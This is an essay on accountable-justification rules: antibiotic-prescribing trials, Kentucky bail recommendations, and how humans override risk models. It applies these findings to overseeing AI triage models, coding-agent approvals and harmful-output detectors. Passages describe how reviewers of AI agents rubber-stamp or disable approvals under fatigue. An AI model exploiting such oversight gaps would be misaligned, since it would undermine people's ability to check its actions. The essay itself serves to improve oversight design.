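Viruses cause most colds, bronchitis and flu, so antibiotics rarely help, but doctors prescribe them anyway. Persell and colleagues suspected that most of these doctors already knew the guidelines, which would explain why more education had changed so little. Until then, doctors could depart from the guidelines without writing a reason. The researchers proposed requiring a reason for prescribing antibiotics but not for withholding them. They called this accountable justification, a rule that anyone choosing the discouraged option must write a reason that others can see.

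When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert appeared with a one-line version of the guideline and a text box for a reason in the clinician's own words. Whatever the clinician wrote went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If she left the box empty, the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." was added to the record instead. If she cancelled the order, nothing was added. The alert did not appear for patients with conditions such as chronic lung disease, because the guideline might not apply to them.

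Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested this for 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice none, some or all of three measures: the required reason, an on-screen list of alternative treatments, and a regular email telling clinicians whether their prescribing rate was among the lowest 10%. Every clinician, including those in the control group, took a short course on the guidelines.

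Among clinicians required to give reasons, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. In the control group it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. The requirement accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point drop, or one fewer inappropriate prescription for every 14 visits. The other 11 points would probably have happened anyway, because of the course, because clinicians knew researchers were counting, or because prescribing was already falling.

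The pilot shows how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the same measures on 28 clinicians at a single Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, almost exactly as in the successful arm of the main trial. But it fell for everyone, including the four clinicians who received only the course, whose rate went from 12.3% to under 4%. Clinicians who had to give reasons had 0.98 times the odds of prescribing of those who didn't, with an uncertainty range of 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot could not distinguish a large benefit from a large harm. Similarly, an AI developer who adds a text box to an override screen and sees overrides fall can't tell whether the text box caused the drop unless some users keep the old screen.

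### After the prompts stopped

The researchers then removed the prompts and emails and kept counting for another 12 months. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | When the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
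| Required written reason | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the control group and the clinicians who had been required to give reasons shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians who had received the emails kept more than half of their advantage. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' guess that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, while the written reason depended on a software prompt. *Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior* similarly found that feedback comparing surgical teams with others still had nearly its full effect a year after it ended.

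The relapse suggests that having to type a reason changed what clinicians did at the screen but left their opinions about antibiotics largely unchanged. An organisation that relies on such a requirement has to keep it in place, and even that may not be enough, since judges in Kentucky drifted back towards their old bail habits while they were still required to give reasons.

### What people write in the box

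The public "no justification" sentence in the record gives clinicians a reason not to leave the justification box empty, but a later trial left it out. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) worked with 48 practices and 22,616 patients who had sudden back, joint or muscle pain or headaches and had not taken opioids in the past year. All clinicians who ordered an opioid saw a short guideline. Some also had to type a reason, but the committees in charge of the record software asked the researchers not to add a sentence when a clinician left the box empty.

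Clinicians prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the control group and 3.6% in the group with required reasons alone. After adjustment, required reasons multiplied the odds of a prescription by 0.74 (range 0.46 to 1.18), so they could have halved the odds or raised them slightly. Monthly emails that compared clinicians with one another had a detectable effect (0.60). The missing sentence may explain why required reasons had no detectable effect, but the trial also had little prescribing to reduce, because the overall rate was 3.1% and Kraemer and colleagues had planned for around 20%.

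Clinicians often give little detail when asked to justify an order. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* collected 560 reasons from 50 clinicians in Chicago who had ordered opioids, risky drug combinations for older patients, or tests that older patients probably didn't need. The reasons averaged 28.7 characters and included "acute pain, short course", "anxiety", "discussed" and "benefits outweigh risk". In about a third of cases, clinicians gave no reason, even though the record would show this. They gave a reason for 76% of the opioid alerts but only 21% of the alerts about unnecessary tests.

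Three doctors then rated whether each reason supported the decision, and for 65% they couldn't tell. They saw only the reasons, not the rest of the patient's file, so many of these decisions may have been sound. Still, a manager reviewing a month of overrides would be in much the same position. The reasons were more useful for fixing the alerts. Some clinicians gave good reasons that the software could have recognised, such as a past cancer that nobody had entered in the right field, and the designers could use these to stop the alert from appearing next time. An AI developer could use override reasons to find model errors in the same way, but only errors that somebody overrode.

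Requiring a reason can also make people think, or make them give up. Jones, Butler and colleagues (2015), in *A cognitive perspective of an antibiotic timeout program*, held six focus groups at an American veterans' hospital that had begun to require a short note from doctors who wanted to continue two powerful antibiotics. Doctors had to justify continuing a treatment already under way, just as hospital staff might have to justify keeping the triage model on. Some participants said the note made them think twice. Others described assembling arguments for what they already meant to do. One disliked the form so much that he or she discontinued the drug instead ("I just DC'd it without even trying"). That would count as a success in the prescribing statistics, and it may have been one, but nobody had thought about whether the patient still needed the antibiotic.

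### A block that doctors could barely pass

The more a rule demands of people who want to depart from a default, the more often they stick to it, even when they shouldn't. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, raises the risk of bleeding. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to see either the standard warning or an alert that nearly blocked the combination. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the stricter alerts and 13.5% of the standard warnings.

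Four patients who needed one of the drugs at once got it late, and the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said the delays harmed none of them, but the board evidently did not want to wait until a patient was harmed. Measured by prescribing alone, the near-block worked well. It appeared 194 times, and clinicians abandoned about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, which is one known false stop for about every 21 extra orders abandoned. If all 85 orders should have been abandoned and no other delays went unnoticed, the near-block was worth having as long as a delay of this kind was less than about 21 times as bad as one dangerous drug combination.

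Hardly any trials of a required reason have looked closely for false stops, where the requirement deters someone from making the right decision. Persell and colleagues planned for this in their Chicago pilot, where a doctor read the files of patients who returned with a bacterial infection after not getting an antibiotic. An AI override screen needs the same check on cases where the nurse considered overriding the AI but didn't. Those cases are much harder to find because there is no return visit to look up.

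### Answering to an audience

Requiring a written reason sometimes makes people think about a decision and sometimes only makes them word a justification for it. In their 1999 review of experiments on accountability, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people who must explain themselves think harder and more self-critically if they learn this before they have made up their minds and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares about how they reached their decision rather than how it turned out, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

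Without these conditions, the effects change. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, which takes less thought. People who have already committed to a choice spend their effort defending it. In an experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989), participants who expected to explain their political views to someone whose opinions they didn't know considered more sides of the question, provided that they wrote down their thoughts before stating a position. Those who stated a position first mostly produced arguments for it. Extra effort doesn't always improve decisions. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountable people sometimes give weight to irrelevant details or pick the option that is easiest to defend.

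The antibiotic alert meets few of these conditions. It appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, with the approved answer printed above the text box. A doctor who has seen it before can anticipate it and reconsider earlier, but on Lerner and Tetlock's account most of the fall in prescribing probably came from conformity. Conformity did no harm in the trial because the guideline was right about nearly all of these patients. The override screen in the emergency department has the same layout. The nurse sees level 4 and knows that the hospital paid for the model. She has to explain herself only if she disagrees, and she can guess what her audience thinks.

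Accountability can lead people to question automated advice as well as to follow it. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had people monitor a simulated flight with the help of an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions caught more of the aid's mistakes than those who didn't. This is the closest of these experiments to AI oversight. Unlike nurses under the hospital's rule, these participants were as answerable for agreeing with the machine as for disagreeing with it. A hospital could copy this by asking nurses to explain a random sample of their decisions, including those in which they accepted the model's score.

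### From prescribing to overseeing AI

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes mPROVEN, a trial now under way that combines a machine-learning model with required reasons. It covers 181 primary care practices of a health system based in Pittsburgh. Every week the model estimates each eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. One group of practices continues as usual. In a second group, clinicians see a flag on the record of any patient above a set risk. In the third, they see the flag and must also respond to prompts. One prompt requests a reason if they want to start a flagged patient on opioids after a year without any, exceed a certain dose, or combine opioids with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative). Another offers naloxone, which reverses overdoses, with the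 order already selected.

Enrolment began in March 2025, and the researchers expect results by mid-2027. Those results may reveal less about required reasons than the design suggests. The main outcome is a score with one point each for a naloxone prescription, a moderate dose and no overlap with benzodiazepines. Gellad and colleagues planned the trial assuming that flags and prompts together would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%, the share without a high dose from 90% to 92.7%, and the share without an overlap from 94% to 95.3%. More than two thirds of the expected improvement is therefore in naloxone prescribing, where the change would come from a default. Clinicians also have an incentive to type something, because a reason of any quality silences the alert for three months, whereas a dismissed alert returns at the next visit where it applies. Clinicians have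 to justify risky prescribing to a flagged patient, not disagreement with the flag, so the trial doesn't test whether people who must write a reason become too deferential to a model.

Deference is the main obstacle to applying the antibiotic results to AI oversight. Meeker and colleagues counted only visits at which an antibiotic was almost certainly wrong, so every prescription that the text box deterred was a gain. Overrides of a triage model are different because some are right and some are wrong. Suppose that nurses who don't have to give a reason would override 20 scores a week, 12 of them rightly. If a text box deters half of the overrides regardless of merit, it prevents six right ones and four wrong ones, and the hospital makes two more mistakes a week than before. If it deters six of the wrong overrides and two of the right ones, the hospital makes four fewer. Lerner and Tetlock's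 conditions, unlike the antibiotic figures, give some idea of which outcome is likelier.

The trials' conditions were also unusually favourable. The clinicians had volunteered, the researchers paid them (up to $300 a month in the pilot), and they rarely saw the prompt. Respiratory infections of the relevant kinds made up fewer than one in 12 visits in the Chicago clinic, and only some of those led to an antibiotic order. People who supervise an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, may have to approve something every few minutes, which causes the same fatigue as too many alerts.

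Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, normally asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In a 2026 engineering post on a mode that automates some of these decisions, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of requests. The burden is formally on proceeding, since nothing happens until the user agrees. But she can agree with one keystroke and without giving a reason, while if she refuses, she has to work out what the agent should do instead. Approving therefore takes less effort than refusing, which encourages her to depart from the default. Opioid prescribers in the trial by Kraemer and colleagues similarly went ahead with the prescription 88% of the time after the guideline appeared.

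A user can have a high approval rate whether she reviews requests carefully or carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. Those 70 may include all 20 harmful requests if she reads every request properly, but only about one or two if she refuses at random. Her approval rate is 93% in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. One way to test her review is to mix some harmless but obviously wrong requests in with the real ones and see whether she refuses them.

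Many users respond to approval requests by turning them off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had evidently switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

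Requiring users to type a reason for every approval would probably produce many entries like "ok" and "discussed", and lead more people to switch to automatic approval. The requirement is more likely to work if the software applies it only to a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, and asks for the reason before showing an "approve" button.

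## Overriding a model's advice

Until June 2011, Kentucky judges could set money bail without giving a reason. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court's pretrial officer phoned the judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision a few minutes later. Defendants who couldn't pay stayed in jail. The state then created a presumption of release without money bail for defendants whom its scoring tool rated a low or moderate risk. The presumption was rebuttable, meaning that courts treated these defendants as safe to release until somebody showed otherwise. A judge who still wanted money bail had to give a reason.

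The tool was a checklist on which officers added up points for such things as missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and the judge heard only the risk level. The law contained no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason of a few words over the telephone, such as "flight risk". The statute, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), requires a written order only when a judge refuses a defendant the $100 credit towards bail that he earns for each day in jail. Another section of the same act required written reasons from judges who refused to release people charged with certain drug offences (Kentucky General Assembly, 2011). A 2015 bill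 in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed requiring clear and convincing evidence and reasons specific to the defendant in those drug cases, a higher standard that "flight risk" would hardly have met.

### What the judges did

Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, studied the results. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, and so overrode the presumption almost two-thirds of the time. Some defendants paid bail, so more than 37% got out. But the share of these defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have freed them all.

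Kentucky's law had a larger effect at first. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of the gain was gone by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. *Judging Risk* describes a similar pattern in Harris County, Texas, where a federal judge found that local judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

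Giving a two-word reason that nobody evaluates is a very light burden, and that alone may explain these figures. The law also called for a large change. Before it, 32% of defendants avoided money bail, and the new recommendation covered 90%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The state chose 14 because it wanted judges to decide differently, and it relied on a telephone conversation to bring that about.

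### Separating the advice from the score

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and a recommendation is advice to the judge on what to do about that risk. Courts usually introduce both together, which makes it hard to know which one caused any change. In Kentucky, however, officers were already calculating the scores by the same method before the law added the recommendation.

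Albright used this to study about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a starting rate of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation didn't cover.

She then looked at borderline cases. After the law, defendants just below the 14-point cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap had other causes, since judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the cut-off more often had a felony record. The same differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 for the new policy. That is an increase of nearly 40% over the 16% of defendants at 14 points who avoided money bail.

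The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges might have been responding to a score they hadn't heard before. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40%.

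I think the most persuasive evidence comes from people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges didn't need a score to see that these people were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright therefore shows that the recommendation had an effect that the score alone did not. She can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the duty to explain a refusal, because both took effect on the same day. For anyone designing an override screen, 30 to 40% is best read as their combined effect over a period that ended before most of the backsliding Stevenson described.

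### Advice as cover

Advice can change a decision even when it contains no new information. Psychologists have offered explanations for why people stay with a default, and Albright adds blame as another reason.

In her model, a judge cares about her reputation. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can prove that he would have behaved well, so the false stop stays hidden. Let m be the probability that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and B the blame the judge would get for it. Let j be the probability that money bail keeps him in jail, and J the cost to the judge of having jailed him. She sets money bail when:

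m × B > j × J

Suppose that j is 50%, J is 1 and B is 5. The judge then sets money bail whenever m exceeds 10%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice, so the blame falls to, say, 2.5. Her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct, although her opinion of him hasn't changed.

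Albright supports this account with anecdotes. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee killed someone, critics called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. Her statistics fit this account, but they would also fit judges who obeyed the legislature out of respect for the law, or who found it easier to agree than to think of a reason not to.

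If Albright is right, a hospital can delete the text box from its triage screen and stop asking nurses for a reason, yet still leave a burden on the nurse who disagrees with the score. If she leaves the confused man at level 4 and he deteriorates, she can point to the score. If she moves him to level 2 and another patient deteriorates while waiting, she has to defend her own decision, which she knows she would find harder. To remove that burden, the hospital would have to change what happens after a bad outcome, for instance by investigating accepted scores as thoroughly as rejected ones.

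A recommendation can also be useful because it protects the decision-maker from blame. Kentucky's legislators evidently thought that judges were jailing too many people to protect themselves, and the recommendation made it safer for judges to choose release, the less popular decision.

Following a model's advice doesn't protect everybody from blame. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed pretrial workers across Virginia, where officers pass a tool's recommendation to the judge and may override it. When the tool recommended releasing people accused of rape or child abuse, some officers overrode it because they feared public anger if something went wrong. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," one explained. Prosecutors had blamed officers personally for the tool's recommendations so often that one agency began to print a disclaimer on every report. For these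 officers, following the advice was riskier than overriding it. Advice seems to protect the people who follow it only if those who assign blame respect its source, and Virginia's prosecutors apparently didn't.

### Are overrides usually mistakes?

Whether discouraging overrides is a good idea depends on how good the overrides are. This is hard to measure because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

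*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how jailed defendants in a large mid-Atlantic city would have behaved if released. The court there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the economists could base their estimates on similar defendants who happened to get a more lenient judge. A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, which is a difference in values and not a failure of prediction, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

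Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The successful judges had similar politics and experience to the others, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference in success to information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to recent events. After a defendant was arrested for a serious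 violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants who had no connection to the case.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a compatible result. Judges who usually followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Most of the extra detentions therefore seem to have been false stops. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from outside the courts, including Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li's finding that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires.

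Human judgment looks better at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and since 2016 a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the program wrong inputs, often zeros for things that had happened, so some scores were wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when the fault had distorted it, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They mostly avoided dismissing a case just because its score was mistakenly low. Their decisions also produced smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

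The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The hotline staff had heard the call and could read the family's records, so they had a good chance of noticing a score that didn't fit. Many of the errors were mild, which if anything makes the result more impressive. The bail judges were second-guessing a score that was working as designed, often because of facts that didn't predict much. An override is most valuable when the person has relevant information that the model lacks, or when the model has broken. A hospital that has just installed a triage model can't yet know how often either will happen.

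### One rule for every override

Suppose a court has ten judges, each of whom overrides the algorithm 100 times a year. Nine of them are right in 40 of those overrides, and the tenth is right in 70. The court then starts requiring written reasons, and every judge overrides half as often but chooses no better when to do it. Each of the nine avoids 30 mistakes and loses 20 good decisions, so together they make 90 fewer mistakes. The tenth avoids 15 mistakes and loses 35 good decisions, so she makes 20 more. Overall, the court makes 70 fewer mistakes a year, but it also halves the overrides of the one judge who was usually right to override.

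If most of the judges resembled the hotline staff, the same rule would do net harm. Having to type a reason discourages people who are busy, unsure or afraid of their superiors, traits that have little to do with being wrong. The requirement can filter out bad overrides only if bad reasons are harder to write down, or if somebody reads the reasons and rejects the weak ones. Bad reasons can be just as easy to write down, since a judge can enter "flight risk" for any defendant, whether or not that defendant would flee.

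Evidence from Allegheny County hints that requiring approval to override a model may deter some correct overrides. When the county's program scored a child's likelihood of removal from home high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff had a slight tendency to follow mistaken scores in exactly these cases, though the very high scores alone may have swayed them.

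Capping overrides doesn't solve the problem. Virginia's guidelines tell pretrial officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations, and officers must justify each one in a short paragraph. A cap restricts good and bad overriders equally if both override equally often, as in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. It also encourages people to disagree by other means. Riley found officers who stayed under the cap by adding comments about a defendant's circumstances without recording a formal override. One said that when a defendant was near a cutoff, they would go back to the entries for employment and drug history to "play with it and change it" and see whether the recommendation changed. An official who reads only the recorded overrides would miss these workarounds, and anyone who later used the altered entries to check the tool would be working from bad data.

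An organisation could exempt people who override well only if it could identify them. A nurse who is right in 70% of her overrides is quite hard to tell from one who is right half the time until each has made about 50, which takes a year at one override a week. Courts with records of thousands of cases per judge can make this distinction more reliably. Slobogin (2024) argues for a presumption in favour of risk-tool results at sentencing, where such records exist. Even in courts, Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker.

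### When the patient sues

There is some evidence on whether doctors' fear of blame is well founded. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the usual dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the usual dose got no similar benefit.

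In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants therefore judged the radiologist much more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI, and at most slightly less harshly when the AI had made the same mistake. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the penalty for disagreeing. A hospital that wants its doctors to disagree with its model when they should could therefore start by keeping good records of the model's mistakes.

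Both experiments used short written cases and individual members of the public, who didn't deliberate as a jury would. The results still support Albright's central assumption that the same bad outcome has worse consequences for someone who went against the advice.

Following the advice doesn't always protect people from blame either. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes social workers who face blame for ignoring the data if they override a model and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company settled with the victim's family.

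Htin would move part of the burden to the developer. When a system causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume the developer had been negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The nurse might then have less reason to fear either choice, though she could still be sued for her own carelessness.

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act will require providers to build high-risk systems so that an overseer can decide not to use one in a particular situation, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An employer could still demand a page of reasons for each override. The provision sets no limit on this paperwork, though at some point it would defeat the purpose of the article.

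### Four ways to ask for reasons

An organisation that wants reasons has to choose which decisions need them. Take an emergency department whose nurses see 500 patients a week. The model is wrong about 40 of them. The nurses override 20 scores, 12 of them rightly, and accept the other 480, of which 28 are wrong. They therefore make 36 mistakes a week: 28 scores that they should have changed and 8 that they should have left alone. If asking for reasons changed nothing, the four designs would produce these records:

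| Who must give a reason | Reasons per week | Wrong acceptances with a reason on file | Wrong overrides with a reason on file | Likely pressure on nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who overrides | 20 | 0 of 28 | 8 of 8 | Towards the model |
| Anyone who follows | 480 | 28 of 28 | 0 of 8 | Away from the model |
| Everyone | 500 | 28 of 28 | 8 of 8 | Little either way, but a lot of typing |
| A random 5% | 25 | About 1.4 of 28 | About 0.4 of 8 | Little either way |

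Requiring a justification only from people who override the model takes little effort, which probably explains why Kentucky, Virginia and Poland's employment offices all did it. It makes most sense where overrides have been measured and found to be mostly bad, as in the mid-Atlantic bail court. In this emergency department, it would discourage 12 good overrides a week and give the hospital no information about the 28 bad decisions that followed the model's advice, which account for most of its mistakes.

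Requiring reasons only from people who follow the model's advice pushes them towards overriding it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court came close to this rule in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. A sentencing judge may consider the score but has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The AI Act has a related rule for systems that recognise people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Both rules apply to decisions where following a wrong output could deprive someone of their freedom, and which are rare enough for people to take time over them. A nurse who had to write 480 explanations would soon be typing "agree", or changing scores to avoid having to explain them.

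A clinician may also be unable to give an independent reason for following a model's advice. Htin points out that hospitals sometimes buy a model because it detects patterns that no clinician can see. A radiologist who accepts such a finding can honestly write only that the tool has a good record on patients like this one, but that is a reason for the hospital to give when it approves the tool.

Asking everyone for a reason treats agreement and disagreement alike, as the flight-simulation experiment did. The problem is that giving 500 reasons a week, at a minute each, takes more than eight hours while patients wait. A court can spare the time more easily than a triage desk, although bail hearings in large American cities last only two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

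One way to reduce the typing is to ask for the person's judgment first. Htin suggests that judges could enter their reasoning before they see a risk score, then reconcile the two if they differ. In the emergency department, the nurse would choose a level before seeing the model's. She would write a reason only if the two differed, whether she kept her own level or switched to the model's. Her first choice would also show what she thought before the advice could influence her, which a reason written afterwards can't reliably show. Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments with this approach have had mixed results, so a hospital should try it on a few shifts before adopting it.

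A random sample takes about 25 minutes a week and would turn up around 70 wrongly accepted scores a year, none of which the hospital would see if it asked only about overrides. Nurses have to know about the sampling before their shift starts, or it can't affect how they decide. Overrides and acceptances also have to have the same chance of selection. A manager who finds the overrides more interesting might be tempted to sample half of them and only 15 of the 480 acceptances. The total would still be 25, but nurses would soon notice that disagreeing with the model made them 16 times as likely to have to explain themselves.

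No published trial appears to compare the four designs directly. One in 20 may be too few to make a tired nurse think harder about a level 4, but the hospital could test this by varying the rate between wards. Someone would also need to check what happened to the sampled patients, because a well-written reason for accepting a score doesn't show that the score was right.

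## Flagging an output or a person

A nurse who doubts a level 4 but isn't sure enough to override it can flag it and leave the decision to a colleague. The burden of flagging depends on who has to explain what, though it looks small because a flag alone neither stops the model nor moves the patient up the queue.

The person who raises a flag may have to give a reason, as the nurse does when she picks one from a list. The reviewer may have to give a reason for dismissing it. A flagged person, such as a bank customer or a benefit claimant, may have to prove that she did nothing wrong. An organisation can set each burden separately.

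### A million outputs, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a company screens a million chatbot outputs for dangerous instructions, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A flag is still much stronger evidence than the charge nurse's three charts, because the detector is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one. But the prior odds of harm were 1 to 9,999, and a flag raises them only to 95 to 9,999.

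If the company blocked every flagged output automatically, it would make 9,999 false stops to prevent 95 missed harms. That is worthwhile only if a missed harm is at least 105 times as bad as a false stop, which may be true of instructions for making a pathogen but is hardly true of rude jokes. Otherwise someone has to read the flagged outputs. Writing a two-minute reason for each of the 10,094 decisions would take about 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, and 333 of those hours would be spent on false flags. Nobody would write a reason for the 989,906 unflagged outputs, five of which are harmful.

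Computer security teams have worked with such odds for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with showing that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. It also cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly two to 13 a day, came from true attacks. In another 49%, the detection rule had correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. Teams often deal with such alerts by writing an exclusion, which stops the rule from flagging that kind of activity again. An exclusion dismisses future flags in advance, so whoever writes it explains the decision at most once, even if circumstances later change.

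Having people review every flag also causes some harms to be missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of the real attacks they look at. When they have time to review every alert rather than only a few, the share of harmless events the company acts on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks it catches also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Reviewers with the same 90% accuracy would wrongly clear nine or ten of the chatbot's 95 true flags, about twice as many harmful outputs as the detector missed.

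That model assumes that the analysts' accuracy doesn't depend on how many alerts they see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops this assumption for people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. In its model, each request tires the reviewer and makes her more likely to approve the next one without thinking, so sending her every request is less safe than sending her a selection. This result comes from a simulation on scored agent actions, not from tests on people, but hospitals have plenty of evidence about how people respond to too many alerts.

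### What doctors do with alerts

Prescribing software flags orders that might be dangerous, for instance because two drugs interact or the patient has an allergy. Doctors who see many pointless alerts tend to dismiss the useful ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. Doctors may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing a message they have seen many times. A hospital with the first problem needs fewer alerts or more staff, while one with the second could start by removing the alerts that repeat most.

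*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors dismissed between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who checked the dismissals judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In one hospital study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, but the researchers chose the drugs because doctors often dismissed their alerts.

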